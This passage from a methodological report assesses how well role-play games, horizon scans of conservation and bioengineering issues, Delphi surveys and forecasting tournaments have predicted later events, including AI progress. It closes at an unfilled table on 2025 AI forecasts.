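*Role thinking* (Green and Armstrong, 2009) then tested whether people could get the same benefit by imagining themselves in each party's position. Across nine conflicts, 27 naval postgraduates were right 31% of the time and 103 students 33%, against 28% for chance. Groups that acted out the roles were right 60% of the time. The advantage therefore seems to come from having to respond to other people, which is also the main argument for playing Intelligence Rising instead of just discussing it.

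### Criticisms of the experiments

*Assessing game theory, role playing, and unaided judgment* (Armstrong, 2002) discusses several objections to the 2002 experiments. Some reviewers thought there were too few participants. Armstrong replied that surveys of experts need only 5 to 20 people, and Green had 21 game theorists. Another reviewer objected that some groups had more time than others. Armstrong thought this was useful because it could show whether the procedure affected the results.

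Armstrong was not a neutral judge, because he had supplied four of the six conflicts and much of the earlier data. He had also told Green that the journal would publish the paper if Green responded reasonably to the reviewers. He acknowledged that researchers who expect a particular result may influence participants, and asked somebody who believed in game theory to repeat the study.

Armstrong also recalculated the results without the one conflict in which game theorists had beaten role-players, by 84% to 76%. In that conflict, a drug company's board had to decide what to do about one of its products, and nobody played the consumers on the other side. That was a good reason to leave it out of a test of interaction, but he did so after seeing the results. Role-play still led by 64% to 37% with that conflict included.

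Other commentators suggested that Green had chosen conflicts that did not suit game theory. He chose the three new ones to resemble conflicts that game theorists had tried to predict. The game theorists did better on these than before, with 39% of their forecasts correct, but role-players were right 63% of the time. There was no evidence that the game theorists had built formal models, so the experiments tested game theorists more than game theory. Of the 558 game theorists Green first contacted, only 21 had returned any forecasts.

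For six of the eight conflicts, the list of possible decisions was written after the conflict had ended. A writer who knows the outcome may unintentionally make it look more natural than the alternatives. But everyone saw the same list, so this would explain role-play's advantage only if it influenced role-players more than the other participants. Green also accepted that eight conflicts were a small sample and that he could not show they were representative.

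### From a pay dispute to a decade of AI

Even if the results hold up, they do not show that Intelligence Rising can predict the future of AI. Green's role-players usually had one decision, about an existing dispute, with three to six possible answers. No facilitator had to decide whether an invention worked. In a five-round game of Intelligence Rising, four teams each take two actions per round, which makes 40 decisions, not counting research.

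Errors also accumulate. A role-play with a 62% chance of getting each decision right would get five in a row right only about 9% of the time, if the chances were independent. A broad pattern, such as a race between two countries, could still be right even if the details were wrong, but nobody has tested whether role-play predicts such patterns over a decade.

The experiments give more support to a much narrower use. For example, a ministry that wants to know how China would respond to a particular restriction on chip exports could list the possible responses in advance, have ten groups act out the negotiation separately, and count their decisions. It could then compare the most common decision with what China actually did. Ten short games about one decision would be easier to check than ten long, wide-ranging ones.

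Role-play can also draw attention to an outcome that people would otherwise dismiss. Armstrong described a royalty negotiation between a forecasting institute and its publisher that ended with the contract being cancelled. The forecast chance of cancellation was 12% using unaided judgement and 42% using role-play. Both forecasts still favoured agreement, but a negotiator who saw the higher figure would have had more reason to prepare for a breakdown.

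### Intelligence Rising as training

Gruetzemacher and colleagues described the game as primarily educational, and for that purpose it doesn't have to predict anything. A pilot can learn from a simulated engine failure that never happens on a real flight. But a flight simulator relies on engineers' knowledge of how an aircraft behaves when an engine fails, and nobody has that kind of knowledge about how governments will behave when transformative AI arrives.

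The facilitators thought players became more open to the possibility of dramatic change, more aware of cybersecurity and computing power, and humbler about their plans after seeing other teams ruin them. Players tended to worry about privacy, misinformation and biased algorithms in the first rounds, and about catastrophes later. But they often resisted the idea that one company could become rich enough to control the future, and the facilitators could not tell whether this was good judgement or a lack of imagination.

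These impressions came from talking to players during and just after the games, so they don't show whether any change lasted. The designers left measuring the effects to a separate evaluation using surveys and interviews, which Gruetzemacher and colleagues listed in 2024 as forthcoming work by Mani and others. For a convincing test, researchers would question players before the game, afterwards and again some months later. They would also give a similar group a talk or a briefing paper on the same subject, since four hours of almost any teaching about AI might change people's views.

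Intelligence Rising could change players' views without making them more accurate. One purpose of the game is to raise awareness of catastrophic risk, and a vivid game could make players too confident that a race is inevitable. Testing what they know about computer chips or how governments work would show whether they had learned something true, but changes in their forecasts would be harder to judge.

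The game can also expose its designers' assumptions, even wrong ones, because they had to turn them into rules that players can challenge in the debrief. The same assumptions might go unnoticed in an essay.

Participants also have to take the result seriously. Green described how executives at Contact Energy, a New Zealand electricity company, played rival managers in a market that was about to change. They behaved so differently in the game from how they expected the market to behave that they ignored the result. A manager later said that the exercise had "already foretold the future". This is one story told in hindsight, and a company has less reason to tell a researcher about a role-play that turned out wrong.

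### Other AI exercises

More recent exercises have covered shorter periods and narrower subjects. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes three sessions for senior officials in Germany, the Netherlands and France. RAND Europe ran them with the UK AI Security Institute and Mila, a Canadian research institute. In each session, 15 to 20 officials played members of a national cabinet during a single crisis.

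Criminals were using FlowGPT, a fictional AI model, for large-scale cyberattacks. In the first of two turns, the officials could pressure its developer, though this meant acting against a company the state had funded. In the second, a rival let anyone download an equally capable model with few safeguards, so pressuring FlowGPT's developer no longer helped.

The organisers wanted to help officials prepare for a crisis, and reported what the officials discussed and which preparations they thought were most urgent. Officials spent time debating whether the attacks amounted to a national crisis because they had no agreed threshold. They also had to rely on the developer's own account of the risks. Shamir and colleagues did not report a comparison with officials who had only read a briefing, so the sessions do not show that the exercise was better than a briefing at finding these problems.

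Science 2030, the role-play about AI in science, covers only five years, so it would be easier to evaluate than Intelligence Rising. The organisers could record the main developments in each session and compare them with what actually happened by the end of 2030. The game's festival listing describes its subject but gives no results.

Shamir and colleagues' findings are easier to check than those from Intelligence Rising, even though they come from three sessions instead of 43. Although FlowGPT is fictional, the officials work in real ministries, where they can test what they learned in the game. For example, an official who concludes during the game that nobody has agreed when a cyberattack becomes a national crisis can check at work whether that is true.

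## Checking old scans against what happened

Five or ten years after a horizon scan, people can usually find out what became of each issue, but few have tried. The scans' organisers have done most of the checking, and they have had to decide afterwards what counts as success.

### What a fair check needs

The first global conservation scan, in 2009, included synthetic meat, which is grown from animal cells. Researchers served the first burger made from it in August 2013. Singapore became the first country to allow its sale in December 2020, but synthetic meat is still a negligible share of the meat people eat. So the issue emerged after about four years, after about eleven, or not yet, depending on how "emerged" is defined. A judge who picks the definition after seeing the outcome can usually find one that counts a doubtful issue as a success.

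Organisers can prevent this by publishing a test with each issue, such as "at least three countries allow the sale of synthetic meat within ten years". The conservation organisations in *Enhancing the value of horizon scanning through collaborative review* did something similar when they named triggers that would make them reconsider an issue.

The judges should have taken no part in the scan and ideally should not know which issues the panel chose. A researcher could mix the published issues with ones the panel rejected, as a comparison, and ask the judges to rate them all. Suppose half of the published issues emerged. The panel chose well if only a tenth of the rejected issues emerged, but not if half of them did.

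One scan is too small a sample for this comparison to show much. Suppose 10 of 20 published issues emerge, compared with 5 of 20 rejected ones. A panel choosing at random would do at least this well about 10% of the time. The conservation series offers a larger sample. Its panels held eight annual scans from 2009 to 2016 and published 15 issues from each, so 120 published issues are now at least ten years old.

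Three measures describe how well a scan did:

precision = listed issues that emerged ÷ all listed issues

recall = listed issues that emerged ÷ all important developments that emerged

lead time = date of emergence − date of publication.

Suppose a panel lists 20 issues and 8 of them emerge, while independent judges find that 32 important developments, including those 8, emerged in the same field. The scan's precision is 40% (8 of 20) and its recall is 25% (8 of 32). A longer list would probably raise recall but lower precision.

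A scan with low precision has not necessarily failed. Sutherland, Aveling and colleagues pointed out in *A horizon scan of global conservation issues for 2014* that an unlikely issue belongs in a scan if its effects could be substantial, so they did not expect every topic to become prominent. If a panel deliberately chose issues that each had a 20% chance of emerging, its precision would be about 20% even if it judged those chances perfectly. Sutherland and colleagues suggested measuring instead whether scanning reduces the share of emerging issues that nobody identified, which is 100% minus recall. This is closer to the purpose of a scan but much harder to measure, because somebody has to compile the list of important developments and others may disagree with it.

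A scan's lead time matters only if it is longer than the time people need to respond. Kemp and colleagues wrote that the conservation scans identified microplastics, synthetic meat and gene editing for invasive species about six years before these captured public attention. The United States banned plastic microbeads in rinse-off cosmetics in December 2015, also about six years after the first scan. But an average over successes alone leaves out the issues that never emerged, which makes a scan look more useful than it was.

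### The first conservation scan after ten years

In *Ten years on*, Sutherland, Fleishman and colleagues (2019) made the fullest check of any of these scans. They wrote a short review of each of the 15 topics from 2009 and counted the scientific papers and news articles that mentioned it before and after the scan. They also scored how each topic's importance had changed, using a procedure similar to the Delphi technique.

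| Outcome after about ten years | Topics | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Widespread salience and effects | 5 | 33% |
| Moderate effects | 6 | 40% |
| Low effects | 1 | 7% |
| Not emerged | 3 | 20% |

The five most successful topics included microplastics, synthetic meat and the use of mobile devices to collect environmental data. If only these five count as hits, the scan's precision was 33% (95% confidence interval about 15% to 58%). If the six moderately successful topics also count, it was 73% (about 48% to 89%). The choice of definition changes the result by 40 percentage points, which is about the width of each interval.

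The intervals allow only for the small number of topics, not for self-assessment, which could push every grade in the same direction. Most of the nine people who wrote the review had been on the original panel. If independent judges had moved two of the five top topics down to "moderate", the stricter figure would have been 20%, with an interval of about 7% to 45%. Checking all 120 older issues would narrow the interval to about 26% to 42% if a third of them had widespread effects, but this would not reduce bias if the same people graded them.

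Counting articles is more objective than asking a panel for scores, but it measures attention rather than effects. If the number of scientific papers grows by 4% a year, it rises by 48% in ten years, so a topic has to grow faster than that to increase its share. A scan can also raise the count by publicising the topic. The review put synthetic meat in the top group nearly two years before anybody could legally sell it, which shows how far attention and effects can differ.

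Later accounts have described the result more favourably than the review did. Sutherland and Ockendon wrote that almost all the issues had increased in importance, and gave changes in denitrifying bacteria (which turn nitrogen compounds into gas) as an exception. This is compatible with the table, since a topic can become slightly more important without emerging. However, four of the 15 issues had little or no effect. Seymour and colleagues wrote that five had "become major global issues", which is stronger than the review's wording.

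The review also repeated a survey of 12 conservation organisations. In 2010, the share of respondents who had not heard of a topic was 77% for microplastics, 54% for synthetic meat and 31% for using mobile devices to collect data. (These percentages match 10, 7 and 4 out of 13, so one organisation may have answered twice or later dropped out.) By 2018, awareness of all 15 topics had risen, and involvement had risen most for microplastics and mobile devices.

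The 2010 answers are the best evidence that the panel was ahead of its intended readers. The increase in awareness since then is harder to interpret, because the organisations had read about all 15 topics in the first survey, and awareness rose even for the three that had not emerged. A survey that also covered some topics the panel had rejected would have shown how much awareness rises anyway. The charity Fauna & Flora International has credited the annual scans with prompting its work on marine microplastics. This is some direct evidence of influence, although the charity was not an outside reader, since its staff have served on the panels.

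### Six issues from the 2016 scan

The organisers of the conservation scans now look back each year at the scan from ten years earlier. In the 2026 paper, Sutherland and colleagues described what happened to six of the 15 issues in *A Horizon Scan of Global Conservation Issues for 2016*, by Sutherland, Broad and colleagues. They did not grade the issues, so the last column of this table is a rough attempt to grade them.

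| Issue in 2016 | What the organisers reported ten years later | Hit? |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial superintelligence | AI now does many conservation tasks, such as identifying species | Partly |
| "Ecological civilisation" policies in China | By 2018, 15 provinces had marked out 0.61 million km² for protection, with plans for at least 3.15 million | Yes for the policy, unclear for wildlife |
| Unregulated fishing in the central Arctic Ocean | An international agreement has prevented it since 2021 | The danger has not materialised |
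| Sound recorders that detect illegal logging and hunting | The technology has developed quite rapidly, and some parks use it against poachers | Yes |
| Rising testosterone in rivers and seas | More people take it, and low concentrations can affect aquatic life | Unclear, as they gave no trend in the water |
| Satellite tracking of ships | With radar and images, analysts can follow vessels as short as 15 metres | Yes |

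Six issues are too few to establish the precision of the whole list of 15, which could be anywhere from 40% to 100% even if all six were hits. The other nine included cheaper energy storage, which has clearly arrived, and osmotic power, which generates electricity where rivers meet the sea and still supplies almost none of the world's energy. Checking all 15 would therefore have added at least one success and one failure.

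In 2026 the organisers singled out superintelligence, one of the six, as an issue that had developed rapidly. In 2016 the panel wrote that AI was improving fast and could already identify butterfly species with 98% accuracy. It also reported a prediction by some AI experts that by 2050 computers would surpass humans in various cognitive domains, including the ability to improve their own function. The panel noted calls for regulation but thought it unclear whether anyone in these discussions was considering the environment.

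This succeeded as advice to conservationists to pay attention to AI. But the organisers' evidence in 2026 was about ordinary uses of AI, namely species identification, sound analysis and mapping, and in 2016 the panel had already described some of these as established. AI systems have since surpassed most people in some domains, including parts of mathematics, and they help to develop their successors. The date of 2050 now looks too late for those abilities. The panel did not define superintelligence, so whether these abilities qualify depends on the definition used.

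The panel also missed the electricity and water that AI would use, an environmental effect that is now obvious, though it did mention AI as a way to save energy in buildings. The 2026 panel described that demand as large enough to limit AI's growth. It is fair to credit the earlier panel with identifying AI as a subject, but not with foreseeing one of its main consequences. AI was not a new subject outside conservation either, since the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* had been a bestseller in 2014.

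### Timing on the bioengineering lists

The two bioengineering panels labelled each issue by when it would be most relevant. These labels are only slightly easier to check than the choice of issues. Wintle and colleagues called relevance "a subjective and fuzzy measure" and defined it as how soon an issue could measurably interact with risks to society.

Referees of the 2020 paper asked which of the 2017 issues had come into effect. Kemp and colleagues replied that a full answer would need its own method and article. They mentioned progress on four of the 20 issues and did not mention any failures. The table below compares six entries from the two lists with dated events, using the workshops of November 2016 and October 2019 as starting points.

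| Entry | Expected | Event | Years after workshop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human genome editing (2017) | Under 5 years | He Jiankui announced the birth of gene-edited twins, November 2018 | 2 |
| Platform technologies for pandemics (2017) | Over 10 years | Regulators authorised the first Covid-19 vaccines built on such platforms, December 2020 | 4 |
| Vaccines and medicines made in plants (2017) | 5–10 years | Canada authorised a Covid-19 vaccine made in plants, February 2022 | 5 |
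| Rules on sharing the benefits of genetic resources (2017) | 5–10 years | Governments agreed to set up a system covering digital gene sequences, December 2022 | 6 |
| Designing proteins by function (2020) | Under 5 years | South Korea authorised a vaccine based on a computer-designed protein, June 2022 | 3 |
| Replacement organs from pigs (2020) | Over 10 years | Surgeons transplanted a gene-edited pig heart into a living patient, January 2022 | 2 |

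(Kemp and colleagues dated the announcement about the twins to late 2019, which was a year too late.)

The clearest error concerns pandemics. In 2017 the panel put platform technologies, which are reusable systems that scientists can adapt quickly to a new disease, more than ten years away. Covid-19 appeared about three years after the workshop, and many of the early vaccine candidates came from platforms developed for influenza, SARS or Ebola. By the panel's own definition of relevance, the label was wrong by at least six years.

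The summary was better than the label. The panel explained why reusable platforms would shorten the response to a pandemic, and warned that political and economic barriers could keep these platforms from the people who needed them. Rich countries did later buy most of the early doses. But the panel's examples were plant-made antibodies and standard components for influenza vaccines. It did not mention messenger RNA (mRNA), the basis of the Pfizer–BioNTech and Moderna vaccines.

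In the panel's defence, progress would probably have been slower without the money and urgency that the pandemic brought, which nobody could have scheduled. But a pandemic platform is meant to be ready at an unknown date. The label could also have misled a ministry that funded the 2017 issues in order of expected timing. It would have put biofuels from artificial photosynthesis, which the panel expected to matter within five years, ahead of pandemic platforms. Ten years later, artificial photosynthesis still supplies no significant amount of fuel.

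Protein design is the best result in the table. The panel said that machine learning was improving the prediction of protein structures, and that this could revolutionize protein design. In late 2020, Google DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 predicted many structures about as accurately as laboratory experiments. In October 2024, five years after the workshop, the Nobel Prize in Chemistry went to work on protein design and structure prediction. The panel also warned of misuse, for example to make more lethal toxins, but no case of such misuse is publicly known.

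The panel's forecast for pig organs is harder to grade. The first patient to receive a gene-edited pig heart lived for about two months. Surgeons in Boston transplanted a pig kidney into a living patient in March 2024, and larger trials followed. The panel was at least seven years too pessimistic if relevance means the first use in a living person, but it may turn out to be right if relevance means a routine supply of organs, since ten years from the workshop is October 2029. The two obstacles it stressed, immune rejection and the unknown lifespan of the organs, still limit their use.

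Plant-made vaccines show why one event may not be enough to establish that something has emerged. The 2017 panel praised the Canadian company Medicago for producing 10 million doses of influenza vaccine within a month, and expected a shift towards production in plants on an industrial scale. Medicago's Covid-19 vaccine won approval on schedule, but its owner decided to close the company a year later, and the shift has not happened.

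Other 2017 entries have done less well. The panel expected criminals to be able to make illegal drugs with engineered microbes in five to ten years. That period ended in November 2026, and there is no well-documented case of criminals doing so on a large scale. The panel also expected crops with enhanced photosynthesis to matter within five years. Kemp and colleagues reported a field trial in which plants produced about 20% more biomass, but that is still far from higher yields on ordinary farms.

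Some hits were also too easy to predict. The 2020 panel put personalised medicine in the five-to-ten-year group, although it reported in its own summary that such treatments made up 42% of new US drug approvals in 2018. An issue already well under way will probably count as a success under any definition, but listing it gives little early warning.

The six examples in the table cannot show that the panels put important breakthroughs too far in the future. An "over ten years" label can be wrong by now only if the issue arrived early, and all six entries have a clearly dated event, which favours issues where something happened. A proper check would grade all 40 entries, but most of the 2020 list cannot be graded until 2029.

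### Developments that the lists missed

Precision doesn't measure what a panel left out. Neither bioengineering list has an entry on mRNA vaccines. In October 2019 the second panel chose edible vaccines grown in plants, and 14 months later regulators authorised the first mRNA vaccines. The panel may have thought the 2017 entry on platforms already covered mRNA vaccines, and its instructions discouraged repeating old issues. But someone who relied on the 2020 list would have learned about edible vaccines and not about mRNA vaccines, which mattered more.

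The 2017 panel only partly anticipated general-purpose chatbots. It expected AI software to design experiments and reduce the specialist skills people need, but it did not foresee that a member of the public could ask a chatbot for help with laboratory biology, which is now one of the main concerns about AI and biological weapons. The 2020 panel did not mention this either, although it was closer to the arrival of these chatbots.

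The 2017 bioengineering panel left xenobiology off its list as too improbable or distant. The field includes attempts to build mirror cells, which are made from mirror-image molecules. In December 2024, 38 scientists warned about the dangers of such cells. The conservation panel included mirror biomolecules in its 2026 scan, after the warning had attracted wide attention.

If nobody on a panel thinks of a development, the organisers need a wider search or different panellists. Somebody did suggest xenobiology, but the panel rejected it, so a wider search would not have helped. The organisers would have had to change the criteria, for example by reserving a few places for unlikely issues with extreme effects. The 2020 score sheets are public, so a researcher could check whether anybody proposed mRNA vaccines that year and, if so, how the panel scored them.

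These three examples do not measure recall. Measuring it would require a group of bioengineers who had not seen either list to name the most important developments since 2016, and someone else to count how many the panels had included. The group should also record when specialists first discussed each development in print, because it is reasonable to blame a panel for missing something a few specialists already knew about, but not for missing a discovery nobody had made.

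### Other scans and Delphi surveys

Scans for invasive species are easier to check because researchers can confirm whether a species has arrived. In a scan for Great Britain published in 2014, specialists ranked the quagga mussel, which clogs pipes and crowds out native species, first on their list. It turned up in a river near London that autumn. The Asian hornet, also on the list, reached Gloucestershire in 2016. Both warnings were accurate, but the one about the mussel came only months before its discovery, too late to keep it out. Two arrivals are also little evidence of how accurate the rest of the list was.

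Specialists in invasive species have an advantage over the Centre's panels. They can choose from species that already exist and study the damage those species have done in neighbouring countries, as well as the shipping routes by which they might arrive. Panels assessing a new biotechnology can't study its effects elsewhere, because no country has experienced them yet.

Japan has a longer record. Its government has used the Delphi technique to survey experts on future technology about every five years since 1971. The experts estimate when each of several hundred specified developments will happen, so reviewers can later check both whether and when each one did. Official reviews found that well over half of the developments in the early surveys had come true, though many of these only in part. As with the first conservation scan, the result depends heavily on how partial successes are counted.

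Kemp and colleagues cited a check of a long-term Delphi survey about health care, in which 14 of the 18 results were accurate (78%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 55% to 91%). This figure is not comparable to the 33% for widespread effects in the conservation scan, because a panel that forecasts the future of health care can include trends that most people already expect, while a horizon scan's panel has to look for issues that few people have heard of. The health result is much stronger evidence that a Delphi panel can judge long-term trends well than that it can find surprises.

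Research questions make no predictions, so a list of them needs a different kind of check. In *Ten-year assessment of the 100 priority questions for global biodiversity conservation*, Jucker, Wintle and colleagues (2018) reassessed a list that conservation scientists had compiled in 2008. They used a questionnaire to rate how relevant each question was, and counted review articles to estimate how much research had addressed it. Several highly relevant questions had received little attention, especially those on freshwater ecosystems, the influence of social structures on how people treat the environment, and the effects of conservation measures.

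Researchers could check the 80 questions on British biological security in the same way in the early 2030s. If few people have studied a question by then, the panel may have chosen a poor question, or the panel may have found a real gap that funders then ignored. Jucker and colleagues distinguished between these possibilities by rating relevance again after ten years. Including questions that the panel rejected would help show whether being on the list made any difference.

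### When people act on a warning

The 2016 conservation panel warned that melting sea ice could open the central Arctic Ocean to unregulated fishing. The area covers 2.8 million km² and lies outside every country's jurisdiction. Commercial species such as Atlantic cod might move into it as the ice retreated. The panel recalled that unregulated fishing had caused pollock stocks in the Bering Sea to collapse in the 1980s. It wrote that a new and uncontrolled fishery was highly likely if international agreements failed.

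The agreements did not fail. Nine countries and the European Union are now parties to one that took effect in 2021 and prevents unregulated fishing for at least 16 years. The panel's warning about a fishery applied only if the agreements failed. It would therefore be a mistake to count the warning as a false alarm because no fishery appeared, since that outcome neither confirms nor refutes it.

This can badly distort a scan's record. Suppose uncontrolled fishing had a 60% chance of happening without an agreement and a 5% chance with one. Once governments had signed, even a perfectly judged warning would have had a 95% chance of looking wrong. Governments are more likely to act on a danger the more serious and preventable it is, so some of a panel's most useful warnings lower its precision.

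The absence of a fishery does not prove that the warning was right either. Ice still covers much of the area for most of the year, and fleets might have stayed away without any agreement. It would help to know, for example, whether commercial fish have moved north and whether fishing companies had planned to follow them.

The agreement also does not show that the scan had any influence, because governments had already begun to deal with the problem. The five coastal states had signed a declaration against unregulated fishing in July 2015, two months before the panel met. The organisers of the 2026 scan wrote that it is impossible to determine whether an issue's place in a scan affected what happened to it.

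A scan's influence on policy can probably be traced in part, at least sometimes. Sutherland, Aveling and colleagues described one such case. The 2012 scan included "sterile farming", in which growers clear plants and wildlife from around their fields to keep food free of contamination. American regulators working on new food safety rules learned about the ecological damage partly from the scan and partly from later research. The evidence for this is weak because it is a personal communication to the organisers. A dated memo or consultation paper that cited the scan would be much stronger.

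Sutherland, Aveling and colleagues thought that prompting people to prevent a threat was arguably the greatest value of scanning. A fair check therefore needs a separate grade for averted dangers. Judges should award it only with evidence that the danger was real, that somebody acted, and that the action could plausibly have stopped it. They would need further evidence to credit the scan with the action. Without these requirements, organisers could explain away every issue that failed to emerge as a disaster averted.

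## Choosing between a horizon scan and a probability forecast

Judges would disagree less about old horizon scans if the organisers had attached a dated test to every issue. A dated test also turns the issue into a forecast question, so anyone can assign it a probability. Organisers have to decide whether that probability is worth having, and what they would lose if it replaced the written description of the issue.

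### Turning an issue into a question

The 2017 bioengineering panel expected new kinds of gene drive to matter within five years. Wintle and colleagues wrote that gene drives could suppress disease-carrying mosquitoes, but might leave a gap in the ecosystem for a new carrier. Researchers were working on ways to limit a drive's spread, such as a "daisy drive", whose parts separate over the generations until it stops working. Other methods, such as releasing sterile mosquitoes, might be preferable.

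A forecast question based on this summary could be "Will any national regulator authorise the release of animals carrying a gene drive into an unconfined wild population between 1 January 2027 and 31 December 2031?"

The organisers would also need a rule for deciding which answer was right. They might require the regulator to publish the authorisation by 31 January 2032, and exclude trials in cages. They would have to say whether a daisy drive counts, since its designers intend it to die out. Without such a rule, two forecasters who expect the same events could answer 5% and 30%.

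By February 2032 the organisers could score every forecaster. Until then, forecasters could revise their probabilities whenever a trial succeeded or a government changed its rules. But the question leaves out the gap in the ecosystem and an unauthorised release, which might be more dangerous than an authorised one. Readers also could not tell from a "no" whether regulators thought gene drives too risky, the trials had failed, or sterile mosquitoes had worked instead.

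Organisers can recover some of this by asking several questions about each issue. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, recommended clusters of early warning signs. Each sign should correlate strongly with the long-run outcome but only weakly with the other signs, so that each adds information. A gene-drive cluster might cover authorisations, treaties on cross-border releases, and the area treated with sterile mosquitoes, but it would still include only signs its writers had thought of.

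### The Brier score

The usual measure for yes/no forecasts is the Brier score. If a forecaster gives an event the probability *p*, and *o* is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, the score for that question is

(*p* − *o*)².

The forecaster's overall score is the average across all questions. A perfect score is 0 and the worst is 1, and someone who always answers 50% gets 0.25. (Some organisations add the squared errors for "yes" and "no", which doubles every score.)

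In this invented example, two forecasters answer four questions.

| Event | Happened? | Forecaster 1 | Score | Forecaster 2 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A regulator authorises a gene-drive release | No | 20% | 0.040 | 5% | 0.003 |
| A benchtop DNA printer sells for under £10,000 | Yes | 70% | 0.090 | 95% | 0.003 |
| A pig kidney keeps a patient alive for five years | No | 30% | 0.090 | 5% | 0.003 |
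| A state joins a treaty on gene drives | Yes | 40% | 0.360 | 5% | 0.903 |
| **Average** | | | **0.145** | | **0.228** |

Forecaster 2 was closer on three of the four questions but has the worse score, because one confident mistake drew a larger penalty than all of Forecaster 1's errors combined.

Forecasters cannot improve their expected score by exaggerating or by hedging. If the true probability is *q*, the expected score from answering *p* is

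(*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*),

which is lowest when *p* = *q*.

*Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* (2025) describes the two skills that the score rewards, calibration and resolution. Resolution means giving higher probabilities to events that happen than to events that don't. If a tenth of the events in a set occur, someone who answers 10% every time is perfectly calibrated but no help to a ministry that has to choose between those events.

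The Brier score is a poor way to judge forecasts of very small probabilities. Suppose an event has a 1% chance and a forecaster says 0.1%. The error adds (0.01 − 0.001)², or about 0.00008, to the forecaster's average penalty. Saying 40% when the true chance is 50% adds 0.01, more than 120 times as much. If the event is a catastrophe, the first error is far more serious, because it understates the danger by a factor of ten.

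### The case for probabilities

Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock are among the main advocates of forecasting existential risk. They argue that tournaments hold people accountable for their accuracy and give them the feedback they need to improve. An expert whose prediction fails can usually claim to have meant something else, unless the prediction included a number and a date.

Beard and colleagues at the Centre have also argued that anyone who sets priorities, or weighs one risk against another, has to quantify the risks, though they thought it useful to explore several possible futures as well. People face this kind of comparison with research that could both prevent and cause a pandemic.

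A probability can also settle a decision without being precise. Suppose a £5 million surveillance programme would prevent an outbreak costing £400 million. The programme is worth funding if the chance of the outbreak is above 5 ÷ 400, or 1.25%. If a panel's estimates run from 3% to 20%, the ministry can go ahead without resolving the disagreement. If they run from 0.1% to 10%, the disagreement affects the decision, and the ministry can pay for more research. The ministry could not draw either conclusion from a list of 20 unranked issues.

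The obvious objection to a probability forecast is false precision. Beard and colleagues gave two examples. One researcher, Love, compared estimates of how often severe solar storms recur and could conclude only that the probability was "somewhere between vanishingly unlikely and surprisingly likely". Another, Hellman, estimated the probability of nuclear war and openly chose his evidence so as not to seem alarmist. Someone who sees only the final percentage would not know about either problem.

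Advocates of forecasting can reply that people who leave out a probability are still guessing at one, and that nobody can check an unstated guess. This is a good argument for publishing a range and the reasoning behind it, but a weaker one for publishing a single probability of human extinction.

### The case for scanning

The Centre's panels mostly use numbers only to rate timing and research priority. This makes sense at the start of an inquiry, mainly because someone has to think of a question before anyone can forecast the answer. Wintle and colleagues recalled that very few conservation practitioners had heard of synthetic biology in 2012. If conservationists had held a forecasting tournament that year, they would probably not have asked about it, and excellent Brier scores on the other questions would have hidden the omission.

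Karger and colleagues accept much of this. They listed finding good questions among ten challenges for the next generation of tournaments, and proposed rewarding people for writing questions and explanations as well as for accurate answers. They also wrote that numbers alone "win few hearts and minds", because people want to know what they mean.

Reciprocal scoring is a more unusual way to deal with slow feedback. The organisers randomly divide very accurate forecasters into two teams, and each team predicts the other's median forecast. Nobody can yet check a forecast about an engineered pandemic in 25 years' time, but each team can find out within days how well it predicted the other's answer. If the teams can't collude and gain nothing by being lazy, their best strategy should be to work out what a careful forecaster would conclude.

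Two teams with the same blind spot could score perfectly under reciprocal scoring. Karger and colleagues called the method a "silver standard" for this reason, and wanted to trust it only where it also reduces noise or bias, or helps to predict real outcomes. It can't establish that forecasters are right about a distant danger, though it can reward them for thinking hard about it.

Numerical surveys can also miss what an expert most wants to mention. In a discussion of *Introducing LEAP*, which presents a large survey of AI experts, one reader recommended ending the survey with an optional space for further thoughts. The organisers already collected reasons for each forecast, but those reasons are limited to the subject of the question.

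Advocates of scanning can answer the charge that nobody can hold a panel to account by saying that a scan is meant to lead to further work. Wintle and colleagues called a single scan "only a first step", ideally followed by exercises on how an agency might act. That answer is reasonable if somebody does the further work. If nobody does, the panel has avoided false precision by leaving the difficult judgement to its readers.

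### The 2022 tournament

The largest test of forecasting on these subjects is the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022. Its 169 participants were a mix of specialists and "superforecasters", people with outstanding records in earlier tournaments. They worked through four stages over four months. According to *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, the organisers rewarded participants both for their own accuracy and for arguments that made other people's forecasts more accurate.

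Outcomes are now known for 38 of the 172 questions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities each group had assigned to AI achievements that later occurred.

| What happened | Specialists | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
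| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| **Average** | **24.6%** | **9.7%** |

Treating the Olympiad result as a yes/no question would give the specialists a Brier score of about 0.84 and the superforecasters about 0.95, close to the worst possible. But the mistakes in the four rows are related, because they all depend on how quickly language models improved.

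Participants underestimated some technologies and overestimated others. The median superforecaster expected machines to capture 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and the median specialist expected 0.60 million. The actual figure was 0.01 million. Green hydrogen also remained much more expensive than either group expected.

Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and both were far more accurate than a sample of the educated public. Taking the median of many forecasts improved accuracy a great deal. But individual participants did not beat two simple rules, one that assumed no change and one that continued the current trend, and even the medians did not beat the trend rule.

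This result is disappointing for expert judgement, but the simple rules had an advantage because many questions were about slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that did not happen. A rule that assumes no change will do well on those questions but will miss every breakthrough, and a horizon scan is supposed to find breakthroughs.

The tournament has not yet shown whose views on long-term risk deserve more trust, which was another of its aims. The Forecasting Research Institute found correlations close to zero between participants' short-run accuracy and their estimates of catastrophe by 2100. A decision-maker therefore can't use these results to decide whether to trust pessimists or optimists about extinction. The next large group of questions resolves in 2030.

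### Newer forecasts of AI

Forecasters have since done better over shorter periods. Around the start of 2025, 421 people predicted how AI would progress that year. Half of them expected machines to outperform human workers at every task by 2030, so the group was not sceptical about AI progress. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compared their median forecasts with the results.

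| Measure | At the time of the forecast | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
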